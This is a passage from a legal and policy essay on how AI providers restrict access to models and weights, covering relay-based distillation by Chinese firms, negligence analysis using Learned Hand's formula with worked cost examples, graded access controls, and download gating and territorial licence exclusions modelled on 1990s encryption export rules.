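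These measures work even when the provider does not know who the user is. They also limit permitted customers, since a developer who wants to find out why a model made a mistake sees only the summary. Older models can remain vulnerable. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up extracting cyber skills from Fable because of its safeguards, then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. A provider that knows this should strengthen the safeguards on its older models too, or stop offering them to unverified accounts.

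Several companies in the Financial Times investigation did not need a relay server. According to The Free Press Journal, Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts through its Singapore entity, and other companies used foreign subsidiaries and Microsoft's Azure cloud. ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions they accessed by VPN. These practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but did not violate American or Chinese law.

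A provider that sells through a cloud company should use the contract to require that company to apply the same exclusions, check who owns large customers, report suspected relays and close accounts when notified. Otherwise a banned customer can quickly return through the cloud company. The February campaigns used accounts on other companies' cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own API.

Some customers have zero data retention, which means the service does not store their requests. Hospitals have good reason to want this. But after Anthropic banned the virology platform's accounts, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that had zero data retention. A provider that agrees not to store requests needs to know more about the customer in advance, because it will have much less to investigate later.

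On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal departments a memorandum on distillation. He claimed that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" (Asia Times). He did not name any company in the memorandum (Defense One, 2026), and the Chinese embassy called the allegation "pure slander" (PC Gamer).

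The White House promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) adds that the administration would encourage developers to share more information, help them detect unauthorised extraction, and work with them to hold those responsible to account.

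The memorandum is a policy statement and creates no duty for developers. Congress has also concentrated on the evaders. A House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act the day before the memorandum. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains that the bill would require assessments of extraction attacks and a public list of those responsible, and would authorize sanctions against them. In a dispute about reasonable efforts, the memorandum would mainly be evidence of what a careful American developer should have known by the end of April.

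Sharing information about relays is worthwhile because relays have many customers. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one provider's discovery can help another find the same network. Competitors should be wary of exchanging customers' conversations, and usually do not need to. Addresses, payment patterns and other technical signs are more useful for finding a relay and reveal less personal information.

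A provider should keep records showing when a warning arrived, who assessed it, what they decided and why, when they closed the accounts, and whether the customer came back. Without these records, it will struggle to prove that a two-week delay was due to careful investigation rather than neglect. The records should also bring together what sales, security and support staff know, because the authorities in the Cadence case combined the knowledge of several departments.

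Records can be used against the provider, because a report of its efforts to stop evasion also shows what it knew. Anthropic's September report would be useful to both sides in a lawsuit. If disclosure only creates liability, companies will disclose less, and other providers and the public will lose some of the best evidence on evasion. Drafters could prevent this by counting prompt disclosure in the provider's favour, as long as the provider also acted on what it found.

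### Did the measures slow Chinese developers?

In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their American rivals, and attributed this risk to reduced access to advanced chips and stronger defences against distillation. It mentioned new defences that Anthropic had described in October, and a report that hidden reasoning had become a problem for DeepSeek. Several leading Chinese developers dispute that they owed their progress to distillation.

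The nine-month gap is a projection. In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind, and the gap would reach nine only if limits on distillation held Chinese developers back further. The article also compares current scores on the Artificial Analysis index, where Claude Fable 5.2 has 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, has 47. But the index had just changed its method, so its scores are a poor guide to how the gap has changed. The gap could also have widened because American developers sped up.

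The most concrete delay appears to be related to chips. Zhipu had expected to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. Lin cites a Reuters report that the model was behind schedule, and that one source thought the new US restrictions on computing power could push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power. Both claims about computing power come from unnamed people.

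The timing is inconclusive. The chip-access rule took effect only on 19 November, and the Commerce Department has given some data centres that already serve excluded companies until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. Some Chinese developers may therefore still have had much of their overseas computing power in November, unless data centres cut them off early. The defences that Anthropic had before August can hardly have stopped distillation, since it attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba by the end of July. Any large effect would have to come from measures only a few months old, or from the answers having become less useful for training.

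Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Lin interviewed, suggests a way to separate the two causes. Limits on distillation should show up earlier because they affect post-training, when a developer refines an existing model for particular tasks. Limits on computing power should mainly affect pretraining, the very large run that gives a new flagship model its basic abilities. Distillation limits are therefore the better explanation if smaller updates slow down first, and chip limits are the better explanation if those updates continue while flagship models are late.

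Comparing developers would also help. Paul Triolo, a consultant who also spoke to Lin, says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek and Zhipu have been working with Huawei on domestic ones. If DeepSeek slowed down as much as Moonshot, that would be some evidence that limits on distillation matter, though a shortage of Huawei chips could cause the slowdown too.

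## Deciding how much control is enough for an API

A provider can nearly always add another check, but every check costs money and turns away some permitted customers, so a duty of reasonable efforts needs a limit. American negligence law has a well-known method for setting one, and courts in several other common-law countries use a similar one. No court has to apply this method to an access restriction, but a judge or regulator who wanted to measure effort would probably start with it.

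### Learned Hand's test

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* was lying at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. A tug's crew adjusted its lines while moving other barges nearby. Soon afterwards the *Anna C* broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and it sank. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had left the previous afternoon.

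In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. He made the answer depend on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if

B < P × L

The probability of an accident (P) is higher in a storm or a crowded harbour. The burden of precautions (B) includes more than wages, since a bargee has to be able to go ashore sometimes. Hand held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and he left open whether this applied at night. The owner lost a third of its claim for the sinking.

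Hand's formula compares the whole cost of a precaution with the whole expected loss, although most precautions remove only part of a risk. Perry (2023), in *Harmful Precautions*, gives an example in which careless conduct creates an expected loss of $200. Spending $20 on precautions cuts the loss to $50, and spending $100 removes it. Since $100 is less than $200, the dearer option seems to be required. But the extra $80 prevents only another $50 of loss, so a sensible person would stop at $20. Perry therefore sets the standard at the highest level of care, x, for which

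(Pₓ₋₁ − Pₓ) × L > Bₓ − Bₓ₋₁

The marginal test compares the expected loss that an extra step prevents with what the step adds to the cost. The Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, did not adopt this test. Its reporters explained that courts usually compare whatever precaution the claimant proposes with what the defendant did. In practice, a claimant who complains about one missing check is asking for much the same comparison as the marginal test.

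Lawyers have already adapted the marginal version to computer security. Under the test in The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021), a company's protection of personal data is unreasonable if adding another control would benefit the claimant and others more than it would burden the company and others.

Whether a precaution is worth taking can depend on the burden it places on others. Perry imagines a bus full of doctors on its way to a hospital. Driving more slowly would save pedestrians $500 in expected injuries, but it would cost the driver $50 and the hospital's patients $480. Slowing down is worthwhile if only the driver's cost counts, but it does more harm than good once the patients' losses are included. Perry finds that courts have mostly ignored losses of this kind. For an API, these losses should count, because the people who lose access when an account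 is wrongly blocked are mostly lawful customers.

### When the whole industry does too little

A provider may argue that it checks as much as its competitors do. Hand dealt with that argument fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*, in a case about two tugs that each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Weather broadcasts had forecast stronger winds, but the captains' own radios were out of order. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios.

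In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held the tugs liable for lacking a working radio, even though carrying one was not common practice. He reasoned that common practice is usually a fair guide to prudence, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged", so the courts have the last word. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and the tugs had no other way to learn of distant bad weather.

The Sedona Conference gives industry custom more weight against a company than in its favour. A company that omits a check its industry generally performs has to justify the omission, for instance by showing that its own method works as well. Following the custom earns a company some credit, but the claimant can still argue that the whole industry has been too slow to adopt better checks.

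AI providers have had little time to develop customs about relays or ownership checks. Hand also had no settled custom to rely on, since some tugs had radios and others did not, and he concluded that those who thought a radio necessary were right and the rest were too slack. Applying that reasoning literally to AI would let the most cautious provider set the standard for everyone. This would be a mistake for checks that exclude lawful customers, because putting a radio on a tug excluded nobody. Anthropic's ownership rule shows that a provider can adopt such a rule and stay in business. Whether its competitors must do the same depends on how much the rule would burden them and their customers and how much harm it would prevent.

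### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 excluded users try to access an API in a year. The provider can add an address lookup, then VPN and billing checks, then identity checks. The figures below are invented, and the costs include the value of the service that permitted customers lose.

| Control | Added cost | Excluded users stopped | Harm prevented at $50 per user | Harm prevented at $1,000 per user | Break-even harm per user |
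|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address lookup | $0.2m | 80,000 | $4m | $80m | $2.50 |
| VPN and billing checks | $0.4m | 12,000 | $0.6m | $12m | $33 |
| Identity checks | $2m | 6,000 | $0.3m | $6m | $333 |

If each excluded user who gets access causes an expected $50 of harm, the provider should add the address lookup and the VPN and billing checks, but not identity checks, which would cost $2m and prevent only $0.3m of harm. If the expected harm is $1,000 per user, all three controls are worth their cost.

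The evasion rate is 8% for the provider without identity checks and 2% for the provider with all three controls. An 8% rate is therefore consistent with reasonable efforts when the harm per user is $50, but suggests neglect when it is $1,000. A regulator that set one permitted rate for every model would be too strict with some providers and too lenient with others.

Looking only at the combined total for all three controls would hide the problem with identity checks. At $50 per user, the controls together cost $2.6m and prevent $4.9m of harm, so the package looks worthwhile, but the provider would do $1.7m better without the identity checks.

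The result can also depend on whether a court counts lost lawful use. Suppose the provider spends $0.8m on identity checks, and the other $1.2m of their cost falls on permitted customers who cannot or will not produce the right documents. At $200 of harm per user, the checks prevent $1.2m of harm. That is more than the provider's spending but less than the total cost once the customers' losses are included.

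Identity checks would look like excellent value if a provider introduced them first, because they would also stop most of the 80,000 people whom the address lookup stops. But the lookup can stop those people for a tenth of the price, so a court should judge an expensive check by what it adds to the cheaper ones.

### Where the average misleads

The $50 figure is an average, and probably very few users cause about $50 of harm. If ten of the 100,000 users would each cause $400,000 of harm and the rest about $10 each, the average would still be $50. But suppose those ten are determined, and all of them get past the address lookup and the VPN and billing checks.

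The address lookup is still worth its cost, preventing about $800,000 of minor harm for $200,000. The VPN and billing checks no longer are, because they cost $400,000 and prevent about $120,000 of harm. Identity checks, which were not worth their cost before, now are if they stop at least five of the ten. If they stop none, the provider spends $2m to prevent $60,000 of harm.

The decision therefore depends on how many of the ten people a check would stop, and no provider is likely to know that. Past evasion rates help little because they are based mostly on the other 99,990 people. This is another reason to refuse dangerous requests from everyone instead of relying on a block.

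Averages also don't show how bad the worst outcome could be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 billion disaster has the same expected value as a certain loss of $5 million, but most people would pay more to avoid the risk of disaster. In *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence*, Markovits argues that the standard formula leaves out the cost of bearing this kind of risk, so people can reject some worthwhile precautions without being found negligent. Few AI companies could pay $5 billion in damages, which is another reason not to rely on the threat of a lawsuit.

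### A graded set of controls

The four grades in this table are an inference from Hand's test and the evidence on evasion, and no statute, regulator or court has adopted them. The controls become stricter as the harm that one excluded user could do increases, and the most burdensome checks apply to the fewest people.

| Access | What the provider does | What it monitors | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
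| Ordinary chat, with limits on use | Checks the address at sign-up and regularly afterwards | Attempts from excluded countries, and complaints from people it refused | The country list and database version in use, and the results of test sign-ups |
| Ordinary API access | Also asks for more evidence if the address belongs to a VPN or the billing details don't fit | Signs of resale, and matches with known relay addresses | Each warning, who assessed it, and what they decided |
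| Large or corporate accounts | Also verifies the company and its owners before raising its limits, and requires it to check its own users | Changes of ownership, linked accounts, and signs of distillation | Ownership documents, audits, and reasons for keeping a suspect account open |
| Dangerous capabilities | Approves every user in advance, wherever they are, and refuses the function to everyone else | Whether use matches the approved purpose, with staff able to suspend access at once | Reasons for each approval or refusal, appeals, and incidents |

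The light checks on ordinary chat are reasonable only if the model cannot do serious damage or reliably refuses to. If researchers find a jailbreak that makes a chatbot help attack computer networks, the provider has to fix the safeguard quickly. Until then, it should restrict the affected function to users it has checked.

For ordinary API access, monitoring for resale matters most. Researchers have counted tens of thousands of relay servers, so a provider can no longer treat resale as a remote possibility when it estimates P.

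If the provider uses a spending threshold to decide which accounts need ownership checks, it should add up the spending of linked accounts. It should also put a small account in the same grade as a large one if it has reason to think the account serves a sanctioned company.

A provider should withhold a dangerous capability altogether if it has no adequate way to check users. Perry notes that some American courts treat giving up an activity as a possible precaution, whose burden is the benefit that everyone loses. Withholding one capability is a much smaller burden than closing the service.

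A written policy is not enough in any grade. Under the Sedona test, a well-designed control does not protect a company that carries it out badly. If a provider has a sound ownership policy but its Singapore sales team never applies it, a court should judge the provider by what the team did. Where lawful, the provider should also run test sign-ups from excluded countries to see whether its block works.

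None of these grades excuses a provider from an order or licence requirement that forbids all access.

### Objections

The break-even figures reduce the need for a precise dollar estimate of the harm, which many people doubt anyone can make. It is hard to say, for example, what it costs the world when a foreign laboratory gets a month of help with its code. In the worked example, the provider doesn't have to choose between $50 and $70, because the decision is the same anywhere between $33 and $333. Security specialists also have established methods for estimating the likelihood of an attack, as the Sedona Conference points out in reply to the cynical view that judges will pick whatever probability gives the result they want.

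Plausible estimates of the harm from a possible attack on a power grid may range from nothing to billions of dollars, so a calculation adds little. A legislature would do better to name the capability and require the strictest grade of control. It should also state which harms count, because the Sedona test counts only harm for which the law already provides a remedy, and a foreign army's gain from using a model may not qualify.

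Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, objects on moral grounds that it is unjust to put people at substantial risk of injury without their acceptance, merely for one's own benefit, even if that benefit exceeds their expected loss. On this view, an AI company cannot justify exposing a hospital to attack by showing that identity checks would have reduced its profits by more than the hospital's expected loss.

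Comparing burdens and losses person by person partly answers this objection. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* describes how a claimant, Calles, argued that a manufacturer should have made its lighters childproof. The change would have cost each buyer a few cents, while a person with children faced an expected loss many times greater. Similarly, if a million permitted customers shared the $2m cost of identity checks equally, each would pay $2. A court might find that acceptable to protect a few people from a serious risk, even if the checks prevented less than $2m of harm in total.

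However, while identity checks would take most customers a few minutes, they might shut out a refugee without a passport altogether. A person-by-person comparison has to include her as well.

Judges also decide after an attacker has used a model, when almost any missing check can look like an obvious omission. The Sedona Conference would judge a company by what it knew or could reasonably have known at the time, and treats the company's earlier risk assessments as possible evidence of what was foreseeable. These records help, but a company may write them with a future lawsuit in mind.

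Hand had better evidence in *The T.J. Hooper*. Four other tows on the same route had put into harbour after an earlier and milder forecast, and none of their captains could have known how the voyage would end. A court could look for similar evidence among AI providers. If several received the same list of relay addresses in the same week, the other providers' responses are good evidence of how serious the warning looked before anyone was hurt.

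Small developers object that they cannot afford these checks. Suppose identity checks cost at least $300,000 to set up, however few customers a provider has. If 1,000 excluded users try to get into a small provider's API, the checks might stop 60 of them. That would cost $5,000 per user stopped, compared with $333 for the large provider in the worked example. Hand's test therefore already excuses the small provider if the expected harm from each of those users is less than $5,000.

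A developer's small size is a poor excuse for weak controls when the potential harm is grave. The Sedona Conference accepts that its test could require controls that put a company out of business if the risk is high and the service does little good. If the service is very valuable, losing it counts against requiring the controls and may outweigh their benefit. A small developer usually has cheaper options than closing, such as selling through a cloud company that already checks its customers or leaving out the dangerous function.

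Over-blocking also harms people, few of whom will appear in court. In *Boykin v. Louisiana Transit Co.* (1998), which Perry discusses, a pedestrian hit by a vehicle argued that the traffic lights gave people too little time to cross. Louisiana's highest court also considered the drivers, because longer red lights would have forced more cars to stop and caused more collisions. The European judges in the Anne Frank case likewise considered the burden on lawful readers.

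Another case in Perry's article is a closer analogy to an API. A man hired a killer through a classified advertisement in *Soldier of Fortune* magazine, and the victim's son and mother sued the publisher. In 1989 a federal appeals court agreed that such advertisements carried a real risk of serious harm, but it thought that investigating every advertiser, or refusing every ambiguous advertisement, would be too great a burden. It also gave some weight to advertising's value to the public. Three years later another federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the same magazine over an advertisement whose wording made the danger plain.

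The two decisions suggest that a provider may serve customers whose purposes are unclear, but not those who give clear warning of harm. An API provider should get less benefit of the doubt than the magazine did, because the provider can examine months of account activity and the magazine had only a few lines of text. To limit over-blocking, the provider should count the people it wrongly refuses, publish the number and give them a quick way to appeal.

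### An open standard or a fixed list

A legislature can require reasonable efforts and leave the details to the courts, or publish a list of steps and treat any provider that completes them as compliant. Two American data-security cases, both summarised by the Sedona Conference, show what the first approach needs to work.

In 2018 a federal appeals court overturned a Federal Trade Commission order that required LabMD, a medical testing company, to maintain reasonable data security. The order did not explain what "reasonable" meant, so LabMD could have faced penalties without knowing what it had to do. In 2015 another appeals court had rejected a similar complaint by the hotel group Wyndham about the underlying statute. That court found the statute gave fair notice because it told companies to weigh the likely harm to consumers against the benefits. A duty to restrict API access should therefore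 set out what a provider must weigh, and an order against one provider should name the checks it requires.

A fixed list of required controls is easier to follow and enforce than a reasonable-efforts standard. A company with five employees can complete the list without hiring a lawyer, and a regulator can check the result in an afternoon. The US government used such a list in the 1990s for encryption software on the internet. But lists go out of date. The Sedona Conference criticises California's data security guidance, which is based on 20 named controls, as cumbersome and static. A list for AI providers that covered only IP addresses and payment cards would miss relays, and a provider that had completed it would have little reason to look for them. Evaders can also read the list and work around it.

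The two approaches work better together. The law could impose an open-ended duty and presume that a provider has met it if the provider follows a list that a regulator revises every year. The presumption would not cover an account if the provider had received a specific warning about it, so a provider could not follow the list and then ignore a known relay. The Sedona Conference proposes a similar presumption against companies that omit a control the law specifically requires, unless they can show that the control's burdens would have been at least as great as its benefits.

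A list of required steps works best for ordinary chat and API access, because one mistake does little harm and many of the providers will be small. For dangerous capabilities, the list should set only a minimum. A provider that has completed every step and still has doubts about an applicant should have to refuse access.

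## Controls on downloading model weights

A developer that publishes weights can screen people only before the download starts. US encryption rules in the 1990s dealt with the same problem, because software posted on a website could leave the country in seconds. The rules listed a few precautions, which are probably the closest American law has come to defining adequate access controls for a digital file.

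### The encryption posting rule

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government controlled strong encryption as a munition until late 1996, when President Clinton moved all but the military products to the Commerce Department's export regulations. Those regulations generally did not cover published software, but they made an exception for encryption software. Posting it on a website that people abroad could reach counted as an export unless the person posting it took adequate precautions.

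The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) set out what those precautions had to include:

- The site checked the address of every computer that requested the software and verified that it was in the United States.
- The site told every recipient that the software was under export control and that they could not export it without a licence.
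- Every recipient confirmed that they understood this.

A site could instead use other precautions if the Bureau, which later became BIS, approved them in writing.

Only the address check verified anything. The notice and the confirmation could not stop a foreigner who clicked through them, but they made it harder for a recipient who later sent the software abroad to plead ignorance, which is useful when liability depends on knowledge.

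The rule listed three precautions but left some doubt about whether taking them was enough. Precautions had to be "adequate to prevent" unauthorised transfers and "shall include" the listed steps, which suggests that those steps were a minimum. If a site followed all three and a student in Sweden still got the software through a computer at an American university, the site's owner could not tell from the text alone whether he had broken the rule. The 2026 licence condition for chips, with its procedures to "screen and prevent" remote access, has the same flaw.

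The rule also covered encryption source code on a diskette but not the same code printed in a book. The government said it controlled the software for what it could do on a computer, not for any ideas it conveyed. This reasoning suits model weights better than source code, because programmers learn from reading each other's code, while hardly anyone learns anything from reading weights.

### Why the government relaxed the rule

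The government made concessions in steps. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) confirmed that downloads in Canada needed no licence. Several of the 45 commenters on the 1996 rule also wanted the Bureau to treat encryption like other software, for instance by considering whether similar products were available abroad. Clinton had ruled that out in 1996, arguing that exports could do harm even where comparable products were available.

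The main change came on 14 January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) exempted publicly available source code from the download checks, even if companies had to pay a fee or royalty to sell products made with it. The person posting the code only had to send the Bureau a copy or the code's web address. In October, the Bureau's second *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) extended the exemption to free programs compiled from public code that carried no such fee or royalty.

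The general definition of "knowledge" leaves open whether it covers people who post code publicly, knowing that someone in a prohibited country will probably download it. In the January rule, the Bureau of Export Administration also decided that posting would not establish knowledge of a prohibited export or count as a warning sign that obliged the poster to investigate. Emailing the code to someone in Sudan still required a licence, according to the Commerce Department's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000). The Bureau therefore distinguished general awareness from a transfer to a known recipient. This distinction supports the narrower reading of "knowledge" for API providers too, though the Bureau made it only for encryption source code.

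Several pressures led to the change. The January rule itself refers to open-source software development, in which strangers in many countries work on the same public code. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* adds that companies, privacy groups and internet advocates had criticised an earlier draft. The EU was also planning to let encryption move freely among its members and some other countries, and the US government did not want American exporters to lose business. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe a long struggle between the computer industry and the government, and report that the industry saw the new rules as a victory.

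A court ruling added to the pressure in May 1999, when a federal appeals panel sided with the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who argued that the licensing rules for encryption source code violated his freedom of speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, so the ruling set no lasting precedent.

The department also conceded in *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* that some products reach customers through so many channels that nobody can realistically control who ends up with them. The government dropped the download checks for these "retail" products as well, but kept its restrictions on seven states it accused of supporting terrorism.

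The law firm Bristows, in *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), thinks the encryption controls failed mainly because strong encryption had become freely available around the world. After that, the controls held back American companies and did little for national security. In its view, today's most capable closed models differ from encryption because they stay on the provider's servers and usually need a data centre to run.

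Neither difference helps much once a developer has published its weights, because the files are then as easy to copy as encryption software was. The need for a data centre still stops hobbyists from using them, but not a large company or a foreign state. The comparison with encryption is weaker where no equivalent model is available elsewhere. In 1999, foreigners could often find encryption as good as the American product. Tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026, however, showed that the best open model was still well behind the closed ones at attacking computer systems. A control on publishing weights could therefore have some effect while such a gap lasts.

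A narrower version of the 1996 list is still in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software* requires a site offering certain encryption products to check that a computer outside the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom does not have a foreign government's address, such as one ending in ".gouv" or ".mil". The site must also give notice of the export controls and have each recipient confirm that the software is not for government use. In 2000 the department gave a similar list when it explained what "reasonable and sufficient screening procedures" meant.

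The surviving check is easy to run, but a French official can pass it by downloading the software over her home connection. The site then relies on her to answer the confirmation honestly. Under the rule, the site must look for one visible sign of an excluded user but need not identify everyone. A modern drafter could use the same limited check for a low-risk model, but it would probably not stop an intelligence service from downloading a dangerous one, since the service is unlikely to use an address ending in ".mil".

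### How a gated download works

Many developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. By default, anyone can download a model there. The publisher can gate a model, which requires each user to request access. Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes the process.

The user logs in to a Hugging Face account and opens the model's page in a browser. On a form, they agree to share their username and email address with the publisher. The publisher can add other fields, such as the user's company, country and intended use, and a checkbox for accepting the licence. Approval is automatic by default, so the user can start downloading as soon as they submit the form. If the publisher chooses manual approval, the user must wait for it to accept or reject the request.

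| Step | What it verifies | What rests on the user's word |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | That someone controls the account | The name on it |
| Extra questions | Nothing | Company, country and purpose |
| Accepting the licence | That this account clicked, and when | That the user qualifies and will comply |
| Automatic approval | Nothing | Everything on the form |
| Manual approval | Whatever the publisher chooses to check | Everything else |
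| Refusal of EU addresses | The apparent country of the connection | Nothing, though a VPN can change the result |

A gate with automatic approval mainly records who requested access. The publisher can download a list of users' names, email addresses and request times, and use it to warn users about a fault or show a regulator who accepted the licence. The list is about as reliable as the old encryption acknowledgement for establishing where users are.

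Manual approval can be a real check, but it takes time. Reviewing 100,000 requests for a popular model at ten minutes each would take more than 16,000 hours, or about nine people working for a year. A publisher can reduce this work by running its own checks elsewhere and sending the decisions to Hugging Face automatically. Meta did something like this when it first released Llama 2, by having users apply on its own website.

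Even a careful reviewer may have little evidence besides the applicant's own statements. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a Hugging Face user named hallowheart asked Meta to reopen a rejected request for its SAM 3 image models and gave an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology. That Chinese university is on the US Entity List, which may explain the rejection, but the post doesn't include a reason. Screening by declared affiliation is most likely to stop people who declare theirs truthfully. The publisher could improve on this by requiring an institutional email address, but that would exclude independent researchers and would not show what the institution does with the files.

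Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not to organisations. This gives the publisher a named person to contact, but once an employee has downloaded the weights, their employer can run them on a shared server for a thousand colleagues. Members of the publisher's own organisation normally don't need to request access unless the publisher turns on a further option.

The publisher can withdraw approval at any time, either by rejecting the user or by resetting the request so that the user must apply again. Hugging Face will then refuse further downloads, but files already on the user's computer are unaffected. Withdrawal is more useful when the publisher expects to release newer versions, since the user won't be able to download those.

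### The setting for EU users

Hugging Face also lets the publisher of a gated model block users in the European Union. The publisher adds one line to the model's settings, and the site determines each user's location from their IP address. The line has no effect unless the publisher has also turned on gating.

A developer that has promised to keep its weights from EU users would struggle to explain why it left this setting off, because turning it on takes almost no effort. The documentation describes no similar switch for other places. A publisher that wants to exclude Britain or Russia would have to approve requests manually, write a program to sort them, or host the files on a site that blocks more places. Asking for users' countries does not exclude anyone if the publisher approves every request automatically.

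### Meta's exclusion of EU licensees

Meta publishes the Llama family of open-weight models. In September 2024 it released Llama 3.2, which included some multimodal models that could process images as well as text. Meta had already announced that it would withhold its multimodal models from the EU, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 describes its grant of rights as "worldwide", but a separate document, Meta's *USE POLICY*, contains an exception that is easy to miss. Under the policy, the licence grants no rights in the multimodal models to a person domiciled in the EU or a company whose principal place of business is there. This exclusion does not apply to people who only use a product containing the models. The Llama 4 policy, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, has the same clause, where it covers every model because all are multimodal.

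Llama 3.3's policy also excludes EU licensees from "any multimodal models", a clause that can cause confusion. In *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, ptrdvn asked whether it covered the 70-billion-parameter model on the page. Meta replied that the model handles only text. A territorial exclusion should name the files it covers, so that users don't have to work out whether a model falls into a technical category.

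Meta backed the licence terms with a technical block. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* records that when Llama 3.2 came out, the multimodal models' pages on Hugging Face carried a notice that Meta had disallowed access in the EU. However, the licence and an address block don't exclude the same people.

| User | Under Meta's terms | Under an EU address block |
|---|---|---|
| A Finn at home in Helsinki | Has no rights | Refused |
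| The same Finn on holiday in Japan | Has no rights | Admitted |
| A Canadian on holiday in Rome | Has rights | Refused |
| A French company using a rented server in Virginia | Has no rights | Admitted |
| A Norwegian company in Oslo | Has rights, since Norway is not in the EU | Admitted |

Employees are harder to classify. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an employee domiciled in the EU may not use the multimodal models for their own purposes. This seems to mean that someone in Lisbon who works for a Canadian company may use them for work, although an address block would stop them from downloading the files in Lisbon. The block would only be an inconvenience, because their employer could download the weights in Canada and share them.

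The exclusion restricts European developers, but people in the EU can still use the models in other companies' products. Meta allows a company based elsewhere to sell products containing the models to EU customers, and allows those customers to use them. A German carmaker can therefore buy an American photo-search program built on Llama 4, but has no licence to build the same program itself.

Tencent, a Chinese technology company, has used a broader exclusion for its Hunyuan models. Some versions of its licence forbid use of the models or their outputs in the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. An American advertising agency with such a licence could use the model to make a video for a client in Chicago, but would breach the terms by showing it in Paris. The list of excluded places has varied between releases, so a company has to read the licence that came with its weights.

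Meta's test depends mainly on where the licensee is based, and Tencent's on where someone uses the model or its output. A drafter who wants to keep a model out of a market needs Tencent's test, or both. Meta's test is enough if the aim is only to avoid licensees there.

### Copies outside the gate

The Llama 3.2 licence lets users distribute the weights and make modified versions. Many people have ordinary reasons to do so, such as compressing a model to run on a laptop. Hugging Face gates each model page separately, so a lawful copy posted on a new page is gated only if the uploader turns on a gate there.

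The evidence that people in excluded places use such copies is anecdotal. In one support forum, a user reported that Meta had rejected a request for a small Llama 3.2 model, and another user suggested ungated versions from a different publisher. But that model handles only text, so Meta's EU clause did not cover it. The exchange shows that a refused user could learn of a copy within a reply or two, but not that anyone in the EU obtained one of the excluded multimodal models.

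There seems to be no published count of how many EU users obtained the excluded models or how many tried and gave up. A developer could measure part of the problem by searching for public copies of its model and recording which have a gate, but it could not count private copies. Download totals for the public copies would include many people entitled to use them and repeated downloads by programs.

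### What an exclusion achieves in law

An EU company that uses a Llama 4 model without a licence risks a claim from Meta, but a copyright claim may be weak. Copyright generally protects human creative choices, and a training run sets the weights automatically, so a court might decide that nobody owns a copyright in them. Meta could argue breach of contract instead, because its Llama 3.2 agreement is written to bind anyone who uses the models, including people who never clicked to accept it. Meta would then have to argue that the company had agreed to a contract that gave the company no rights in the model, which seems an awkward position.

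These doubts probably matter less to large companies than to individuals. A bank's lawyers will not want to count on a court deciding that copyright does not cover weights, and investors and business customers often ask which licences a company's software depends on. Public catalogues such as ScanCode LicenseDB also make restrictive terms easier to find. A territorial exclusion can therefore keep many established firms away from a model even though it involves no verification, but it gives a student working on a personal project much less reason to stay away.

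A licence term alone is not enough for a developer with a duty to keep its weights out of the EU, because it relies on the downloader's honesty, as did the declaration that the Court of Justice rejected in the Anne Frank case. The term is useful when combined with a gate and an address block, because the developer can then act against a known company that ignored it.

The exclusion may also change who has to comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025 the Act has generally required the provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a developer can clearly exclude the EU market, including the use of its model in other companies' products there. A company that still builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU then takes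 over the provider's duties. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission can revise them.

Meta's terms probably do not shift these duties. Meta refuses licences to EU companies but expressly allows other companies to sell products containing its models in the EU, which is hard to describe as a clear exclusion of the EU market. Terms like Tencent's are more likely to shift the duties, provided that the developer doesn't sell the model to European customers itself.

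### A developer, a re-uploader and an EU company

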